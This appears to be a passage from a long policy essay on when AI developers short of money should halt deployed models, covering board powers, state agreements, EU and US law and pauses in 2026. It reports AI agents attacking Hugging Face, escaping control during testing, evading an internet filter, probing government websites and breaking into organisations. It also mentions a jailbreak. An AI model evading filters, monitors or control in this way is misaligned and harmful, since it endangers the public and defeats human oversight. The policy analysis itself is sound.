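Anthropic's reply rests largely on its founders, whom its prospectus calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. He may well mean it, but Anthropic had just raised more money than any developer ever had in a share sale, and no one has seen how the founders would vote if the company were running out of money.

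### OpenAI's promises to two states

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and appoints its directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on certain conditions, not to object. The main texts are the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

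Two of the conditions go further than anything disclosed at Anthropic. On safety and security issues, the directors of the business must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The wording appears to exclude lenders' interests as well as shareholders', so it should apply fully even when the company is short of money.

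The other condition concerns the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees model development and deployment. The committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions and can require measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the business, though he may attend that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members.

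These promises are ambiguous about a deployed model whose safety budget is shrinking. "Release" normally means making a model available, and a model that customers have used for a year has already been released. The committee's remit does include deployment, and it can require "mitigation measures", which might reasonably include withdrawing a model. But a company that wanted to keep its income could argue that the text doesn't give the committee that power.

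"Safety" is also hard to define. If OpenAI dismissed half of its reviewers to save cash, it could call this a budget decision, subject to the ordinary balancing duty, or a safety decision, in which money is irrelevant. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has not explained publicly how it interprets "safety and security". For a developer in financial trouble, that definition could determine whether the board may consider money at all.

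Finally, a board guided by OpenAI's mission may still consider revenue. A director could argue that humanity benefits if OpenAI survives to build advanced AI before a less careful rival does, and that OpenAI survives only if the model keeps earning money. The director would not have to appeal to shareholders' interests to reach the result they would want. This argument is harder to guard against because it might be correct in some cases.

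Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is the best available evidence for board discretion at a frontier developer, although neither the dates nor the reasons are public. It concerns models awaiting release, and delaying those costs less than halting a model with paying customers.

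Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. It also questioned what the members knew before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not known whether anyone told the committee. If nobody did, the failure would resemble the one at Blue Bell, where managers received warnings but did not pass them on.

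OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its controls and investing significantly more in its ability to intervene, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also gave the committee oversight of the investigation. In September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). This shows that its managers, at least, were willing to hold back a product.

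Critics also object that nearly the same people sit on both boards. The undertakings gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met that deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, noted that this still left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards. OpenAI has agreed to train those directors every year on their duty to the mission.

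### Whether the powers would hold

OpenAI's history gives reason to doubt that a board's formal powers are enough. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable equity pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that the same could not happen at Anthropic.

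OpenAI's board lost even though the company was not short of money that week. A developer in a cash crisis would depend even more on its investors and staff. If its directors halted the main product, a lender could refuse to extend a loan and engineers could leave for a rival, and neither would require a shareholder vote.

Investors could also ask for the rules to change. A critic quoted by Fortune expected that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure hindered a share sale at a good price. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the mission or a material reduction in its control of the business. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The memorandum gives the attorney general time to investigate but no explicit veto.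 The Foundation's board can also give up the special shares through which it controls the company.

Even so, the undertakings give someone outside OpenAI a reason to monitor the company and a way to intervene. A San Francisco court can hear disputes under the California memorandum, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent and has published no comparable agreement with a state.

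Both states have begun examining OpenAI's conduct. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's justice department served the company with an investigative subpoena. On 16 November California sued both the Foundation and the business. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The allegations concern testing more than deployed models. California sued under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that have signed no undertakings.

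## Giving the decision to an outside authority

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for a law that would let the government stop companies like his. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a pace of development that safety work can match. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could then block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei proposed no values for the capability thresholds, which a qualified agency would set.

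A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, asking for safety standards that all developers share, so that cautious companies do not lose business to careless ones. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" and did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out that Altman and Brockman gave governments no specific role and did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

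An agreement among companies is weakest in a funding crisis, because a company that can no longer afford its safeguards is the most tempted to leave. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

Both proposals mainly concern capabilities that outgrow safeguards. Lawmakers would have to extend the proposals to cover a developer whose safeguards shrink because it lacks money.

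### Why the company should not decide alone

A developer that halts a model loses the fees from it and receives nothing from the people the halt protects. After a major loss, the developer needs those fees more, and its lenders, investors and staff have more power over it. A regulator earns nothing from the model and has no loans to renew. In a democracy, the regulator also answers, at least indirectly, to the people at risk, most of whom have no other say in the decision.

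A company can also cancel its own promises, but a legal duty binds it until legislators change the law, which usually takes longer than a board decision.

Competition is another reason to give the decision to an outside authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Suppose investors retreat from AI, leaving two developers with underfunded safeguards, and each earns $300 million a month from a similar model. If one restricts access alone, it loses $150 million a month, $100 million of it to its rival. If both restrict access, each loses only $60 million a month because customers have fewer alternatives. A board willing to give up $100 million a month for safety would therefore restrict access only if its rival did too. Acting alone would also achieve less, because two-thirds of the lost business would move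 to an equally badly monitored model. An authority could order both companies to restrict access at once.

This argument is much weaker when only one developer has a major loss. If its rival has fully funded safeguards, customers who switch make everyone safer, and there is no reason to restrict the rival too. The struggling company has a conflict of interest in either case, which is the better reason to give someone else the power to halt its model.

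Lawsuits already put some outside pressure on developers, and Amodei wants to keep it. In a passage that appears in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that complying with a new AI law should not shield a company from liability. He therefore rejects the kind of bargain that the Price-Anderson Act offers nuclear operators. He also says that liability is not enough by itself, and Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, agrees.

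Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further and proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Regulators would still need a rule for models the ban allowed, since those can also lose their safeguards.

### What the European Commission can do

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to request that a company restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it, where "necessary and appropriate". General-purpose models are those that can perform many tasks. The Commission may also request safety measures if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

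A company that fails to comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these fines.

The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. For example, a developer in financial trouble might promise to keep review coverage above 90% or to restrict access. It could not drop that promise if its finances got worse.

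Article 93 does not mention a company's finances, so a cash shortage is not in itself a ground for withdrawing a model, nor is financial health a defence against withdrawal. The power covers only the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep running it elsewhere with the same weak safeguards.

The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes closer to the question of money. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

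Under that chapter, a developer sets criteria in advance for how much systemic risk it will accept, and may continue to offer a model only if the risk meets them. If the risk becomes unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will, the developer must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Its management must also oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power, to the people responsible for systemic risk.

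A budget cut could therefore breach the Code before the model harms anyone. When the developer in the safety-case example cut its review coverage to 60%, the expected harm rose above the limit the developer had set. Its resources were no longer appropriate by its own criteria, and it could not keep offering the model unchanged. A smaller cut that kept expected harm within the limit would probably have been permissible.

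A company that cannot renew its reviewers' contracts should restrict access to the model before the contracts expire, because it has a duty to act on foreseeable risk. This duty partly solves the timing problem with safety cases.

But the Code sets no minimum budget, and each company writes its own criteria. A struggling developer could loosen its criteria and then argue that 60% coverage was appropriate under them. Breaking the Code does not lead directly to a fine, although it would weaken the company's claim that it complies with the Act and give the Commission a reason to investigate.

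Fines are a poor remedy here. The developer in the going-concern example expected $20 billion in receipts for the year and saved $1 billion by cutting safety staff. If all those receipts counted as turnover, the largest possible fine would be $600 million, which is less than the saving. Paying it would also leave even less money for safeguards. An order to restrict access would reduce the danger more directly.

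### What US laws cover

American states have mostly required disclosure. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws because these "felt like all that was possible".

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promised a level of monitoring in its framework and then stopped paying for it could face a penalty, but $1 million is 0.1% of what the invented developer saved. The company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum safety budget or give anyone the power to halt a model.

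New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, negotiated with the governor, relies instead on published frameworks and incident reports, much as California's does. New York gave the oversight work to its Department of Financial Services, which has long examined banks and insurers. But the Act concerns safety, so it does not give the department the job of judging whether an AI developer can pay its bills.

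Illinois chose audits in SB 315. An outside auditor who checked a developer's safeguards every year might discover that half the reviewers had left, which the company might never mention in a published framework. But an audit finding does not stop a model unless someone has the authority to act on it, and an annual audit could come many months after the developer cut its safeguards.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company can leave it without breaking the law, and no official can use it to halt a model or make a developer set money aside.

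The most direct controls over particular companies come from other sources, such as the commitments OpenAI made to two attorneys general. In June 2026 the federal government also showed that it could use a law written for another purpose to remove a widely used model from service.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

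The order did not formally require a general shutdown, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and knew Anthropic could not comply any other way. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

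The government cited national security, though Anthropic said the letter contained no details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might give people access to Fable's hacking abilities. It said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic also argued that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Its strategy was to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and to monitor use closely enough to catch those that succeeded. A developer that had already cut its monitoring could not honestly make this argument. The same jailbreak would be more dangerous on that developer's model, and a regulator would have a better reason to intervene.

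The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

None of the official statements or news accounts links the suspension to Anthropic's funding, so the case gives no evidence about how a government would treat a developer that could not pay for its safeguards. It does show that a government can force a popular model offline within hours, and that the process can be very poor.

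### Arbitrary or political use

The suspension is the best recent evidence for people who don't trust officials with this power. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, set off the events that led to the suspension. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also builds its own AI models. Its warning may have been sincere and correct, but a company with commercial interests in the outcome should not be able to get a model withdrawn on its word. A rival could just as easily report that a financially weak developer was neglecting its safeguards.

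Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam also expected the largest companies to write the rules and shut out their competitors.

Responding to a similar charge of regulatory capture, Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while favouring smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempted companies with low revenue or training costs. Those exemptions help start-ups, but they do little for a large developer that has just lost most of its money. Requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are funded could still favour the richest companies, but the reason would be that they could afford to run their models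 properly.

Supporters of blocking powers mostly respond to the danger of abuse by asking for a better procedure. Anthropic complied with the June order but said a law should allow such action only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". MacKenzie reported that Brad Carson, president of the policy group ARI, wanted officials to treat the whole industry consistently and without favour. Lawfare argued that Congress would have to set standards if the federal government intended to switch frontier models on and off.

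The authority could be required to publish its reasons and the supporting test results, except for details that would help attackers. Its order could expire after a fixed period unless the authority justified renewing it, as a bank regulator must when it delays a takeover. The company could appeal quickly to a court.

None of this would stop a determined government from misusing its other powers, and a new AI law would not by itself repeal export controls. But without such a law, governments can still use crude powers without a proper hearing. The objection is therefore a better argument for limiting the power than for leaving the decision with the company.

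A mistaken suspension does more harm when a developer is short of money. The hypothetical developer in the going-concern example had a margin of $500 million. If its model earned $1 billion a month and was wrongly suspended for as long as Fable was, the company would lose about $630 million and be unable to meet its obligations. Even the threat of an order would then give officials great influence over the company. An authority should therefore be able to order narrower restrictions, and should normally try them before a full halt unless the danger is immediate.

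### Whether officials would know enough

Officials may not understand models well enough to judge them, and AI companies can usually pay specialists more than a government can. If Anthropic's account of the June suspension is accurate, officials halted a model because of abilities that rival models also had. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check its claim against the letter, which gave no details.

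The relevant knowledge existed. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic's staff worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations, and together they spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. It is unclear whether anyone consulted those testers before sending the letter.

Amodei proposes licensed testers and evaluators with the same access as employees, which he compares to bank supervision. These evaluators would be particularly useful in a funding shortfall because they could see a review team shrinking long before the company published anything. There may not be many of them, though. Apollo Research assigned six people to its first assessment at OpenAI.

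A funding shortfall is also easier to judge than a new capability. If the developer has committed to reviewing 90% of flagged sessions, an authority can check whether it still does so and has the money to continue, without settling how dangerous the model is. Specialists would still have to test the filters.

### Acting in time

An authority can act too slowly or too quickly. After seven months, US supervisors had still not finished their enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank. A developer with four months of safety funding would have run out of money by then. In June the Commerce Department acted at once, but Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

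A temporary order could help with both problems. The authority might restrict a model immediately, but then have, for example, 14 days to publish its evidence and hear the company's reply before the order expired. A restriction that short would rarely bankrupt a company.

Another solution is to make waiting the default. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend it. The company could not go ahead sooner just because officials were slow.

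A deployed model needs a different arrangement because customers already use it. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) includes a suggestion to assess each company's most capable models every quarter. A law could require the developer to prove at each assessment that its safeguards work and are funded for the coming months. If the developer sent no proof by the deadline, the law could require it to limit the model to approved customers. The developer then couldn't gain time by withholding information, and officials wouldn't have to win a long argument before the limit took effect.

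This would also extend Amodei's plan to older models. According to Diario TI, companies would assess risk when they began training a new frontier model, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. A model that customers have used for a year may not reach any of those stages again. Axios reported that Amodei asked in June for the government to have the power to block or reverse a deployment. A law would need to include the power to reverse one.

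### If the authority runs short of money

A government can cut an authority's budget for ordinary political reasons, or because it wants the authority to leave a favoured company alone. A recession could also reduce public spending just as developers are laying off their own safety staff.

Fees from developers would make the authority less dependent on annual budgets. The FDIC, for example, is funded mainly by premiums from banks. But there are thousands of banks and only a handful of frontier developers. If five developers each paid $40 million a year towards a $200 million authority, the failure of one would remove a fifth of its income just when it had the most work to do. The authority should therefore collect at least a year's fees in advance. Parliament or Congress should set the amount, so that companies could not threaten to pay less after an unwelcome decision.

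Lawmakers must also decide what happens if the authority cannot carry out an assessment. If models stay in service by default, a government can disable the oversight system by cutting the authority's staff. If permission lapses by default, the same cuts would force safe models offline and punish developers that had paid for all their safeguards. A reasonable compromise would let a licensed outside tester renew the permission for one quarter, provided the developer had paid for the test in advance and had no say in choosing the tester.

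## The case for continuing, and what developers did in 2026

Halting a model can leave people less safe. The developer gives up fees that could have paid for safeguards, but it must still protect the stored model from theft. Customers who rely on the model lose it, and some may move to a less careful rival. People who want to keep a model running through a shortfall can therefore argue for it on safety grounds.

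### When the fees pay for the safeguards

The argument from revenue is fairly easy to check because it depends on one model's income and costs. In the insolvency example, running Model A left the company $150 million a month better off than halting it would have, even after $60 million for safeguards, so halting it to save the $60 million would be a mistake. The $150 million is enough to pay for full safeguards on two more models of the same size.

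Model B earned too little to cover its own safeguards, so its fees are no reason to keep it in service.

Even for Model A, the argument works only if the fees fund the safeguards before anything else. Otherwise, a developer might tell the public that the model's income funds its safety work, then spend that income on computing power it reserved two years ago. A board that relies on the argument should pay the first $60 million of each month's fees into a separate safety account. If lenders or managers won't allow that, the board shouldn't rely on the argument.

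Users' dependence on a model is a good reason to withdraw it gradually, but a weaker reason to keep it available to everyone. For example, the developer could keep serving hospitals that use it for network security and exclude most other users, which would also leave its staff fewer sessions to review.

The argument from dependence is also hard to apply to the same customers as the claim that rivals would take the developer's place. Customers who can switch to a rival in an afternoon don't depend on this particular model, and rivals can't replace it for those who are unable to switch. Both arguments can be true of different customers, so a board should ask which customers each one describes.

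### Whether a rival would do more harm

The developer in the safety-case example expected four serious harms a year once its staff could review only 60% of flagged sessions. If it halts the model, and two-thirds of the dangerous use moves to an equally capable rival while the rest stops, the number of serious harms will depend on what share of flagged sessions the rival reviews.

| Rival's review coverage | Expected harms a year after the halt |
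|---|---|
| 95%, as the developer had before its cuts | 0.3 |
| 60%, as the developer has now | 2.7 |
| None | 6.7 |

Halting does more harm than continuing only if the rival reviews less than 40% of flagged sessions. If all the dangerous use moves to the rival, halting does more harm whenever the rival reviews less than 60%.

The replacement argument can therefore be correct, particularly if the alternative is an equally capable model that anyone can download and nobody monitors. But dangerous users could already download that model, and those most worried about monitoring probably have. A developer that has just lost more than a third of its review capacity also can't assume it is more careful than its competitors. It would need evidence about their safeguards, which they may not publish.

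### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, makes a broader version of this argument that covers training as well as deployment. Under the first version, in 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

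Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for replacing that commitment on 24 February 2026. One was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models become available before such studies finish. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

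Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly and were prioritising competitiveness and growth, when it had hoped they would respond as models became more dangerous. Its third was that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its upper safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

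In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

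The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still commits the company to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and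 it would delay until its own protections were at least as good.

A developer with careless rivals close behind it would meet neither condition. In April, after readers questioned the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate. The revised policy also says that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. But being free to pause does not oblige a struggling company to do so.

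*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The old pledge was therefore never as binding as many people thought, but Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse.

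None of the three reasons for the change was a shortage of money. Anthropic said it had put its existing protections in place at reasonable cost, and it plans to maintain or improve those against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other developers do. If it stopped paying for those protections, it would depart from its own plan and could not justify doing so by pointing to its rivals.

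The policy is weaker on other safeguards. If Anthropic cut its review team, it would have to report any noteworthy change, generally in its next risk report, and make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. A report may leave out the 30 days before its publication. If Anthropic made the cut at the start of those 30 days and published the following report six months after that one, the public might not learn of the cut for about seven months.

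Anthropic limits its own use of the replacement argument. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve each risk report. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic must then explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and the benefits of keeping its existing models. A developer in financial trouble should have to do at least as much before citing its rivals as a reason to keep running a poorly monitored model.

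### The argument for shutting down

Some critics want a frontier company to close voluntarily and announce that it doesn't know how to make powerful AI safe. Governments would find it hard to ignore the voluntary closure of a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It might also persuade other developers that a joint slowdown was possible, since several have said they would prefer to go slower if their rivals did. Even some supporters of the idea think a closure would probably fail on its own, but they still prefer it to racing ahead while doing a little safety research.

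A common objection to halting is that the most careful company would no longer do safety research. Supporters of halting reply that it could spend all its remaining money on research and on negotiating a slowdown. Much of that research doesn't need the newest models, and rivals might provide access to theirs. Others worry that investors would sue. Supporters think the threat of a lawsuit is a terrible reason to risk a catastrophe, and directors of a public benefit corporation have considerable freedom to put safety ahead of profit.

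Another objection, that people might not believe the company's explanation, matters more after a major loss. If a developer that was losing money closed and blamed the dangers of AI, many would conclude that it had failed and was making excuses. People might believe OpenAI or Anthropic, but they probably wouldn't believe a smaller company.

A shutdown is most likely to persuade people that AI is dangerous when the company could easily afford to continue. A developer that halts its model after its funding has collapsed will persuade few people, because it might have had to close anyway. A developer in that position should halt the model only if doing so directly makes people safer.

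Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, the benefits of the technology, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they couldn't. He also thinks a careful company improves the rest of the industry, because its competitors have to match its practices to attract staff and customers. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one, which is some evidence for this.

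Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) took the danger from rivals seriously but still wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious about an international deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

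This dispute is mostly about building new models. Withdrawing a model that customers have used for a year could give an authoritarian state the lead only if the lost fees slow the developer's next model. A board deciding whether to halt a deployed model should use arguments about the global race only if it can show that the lost fees would have this effect.

### Pausing together

If rivals would otherwise fill the gap, developers could agree to stop at the same time. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

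1. Developers or outside specialists test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further training and deployment of that model and of similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause their work on similar models.
4. Staff investigate the capability and add protections.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

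Under the scheme, developers would also restrict access to similar models they have already deployed, which they can do only if they haven't released those models for download. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor or the law.

Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, and how similar another model must be before its developer must also pause. They also warned that an agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law, and suggested that notifying developers through a third party could avoid some of the problems. Amodei said in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

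The scheme doesn't fit a funding shortfall at one company, because the shortfall doesn't make other companies' models more dangerous. If investors abandoned the whole industry, developers would need a different agreement, perhaps one requiring each to restrict access when an outside auditor found its review coverage below a common minimum. An agreement on a safety standard would probably also be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to stop selling.

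### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Both companies stopped valuable work during 2026, despite the competition. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Amodei's November essay and press reports.

| Date | Company and trigger | What stopped | Duration | Known cost | Model already serving customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
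| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI, after its agents attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | No known figure | No |
| 31 August (disclosed) | Anthropic, after its models broke into three organisations during tests | Higher-risk training environments; outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the environments | No known figure | No |
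| By 25 September | OpenAI, after an agent in training evaded an internet filter | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | "Real competitive cost", no figure | Unclear |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI, over unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No known end date | No known figure | No |
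| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic, to meet a higher standard; no incident | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No known figure | No |

Some of the triggers are uncertain. The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to the agent that evaded the filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. For GPT-6.1 Astra, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

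The September pause is also the only entry that might have affected customers. As OpenAI worded it, the pause covered running its most capable models with tools, which customers also do, but press reports described it as a pause in training. The clearest case of customers losing a frontier model in 2026 was the June suspension of Fable 5, which the US government ordered.

Anthropic continued smaller research projects while it delayed training its next model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Separately, the company postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

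*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticized a related promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. He compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was offering to slow to about 85.

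### Whether they could afford it

These decisions show that a well-funded developer can afford to delay training and releases. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't prove that investors approved of the delay, but it suggests they didn't see it as a disaster.

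Neither company has given a dollar figure for its losses. Amodei called launch delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. That delay was longer, but it also involved an unreleased model.

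Delaying a new model puts future income at risk, while halting a deployed one ends current income immediately. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue ran at about $68 billion a year, so switching off every model for six weeks would lose it roughly $7.8 billion, or about 3% of the $237 billion it had after its share sale. Some customers might never return, and the computing bills would continue, but Anthropic could have survived this in November. A company in that position would be misleading people if it said it couldn't afford to halt one model.

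The developer in the going-concern example could say so honestly, because losing even a month's fees would leave it unable to meet its obligations.

The 2026 decisions are weak evidence of how such a company would behave. Safety incidents or concerns prompted all five, and both companies could raise money at the time. Anthropic was preparing the largest share sale on record or had just completed it, and one estimate of the OpenAI nonprofit's stake implied that the whole company was worth about $800 billion. Neither company had to choose between pausing a model and paying its staff. The decisions are better evidence that managers will sometimes accept a delay for safety than that they would give up fees their company needed to survive.

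### Promises of computing power

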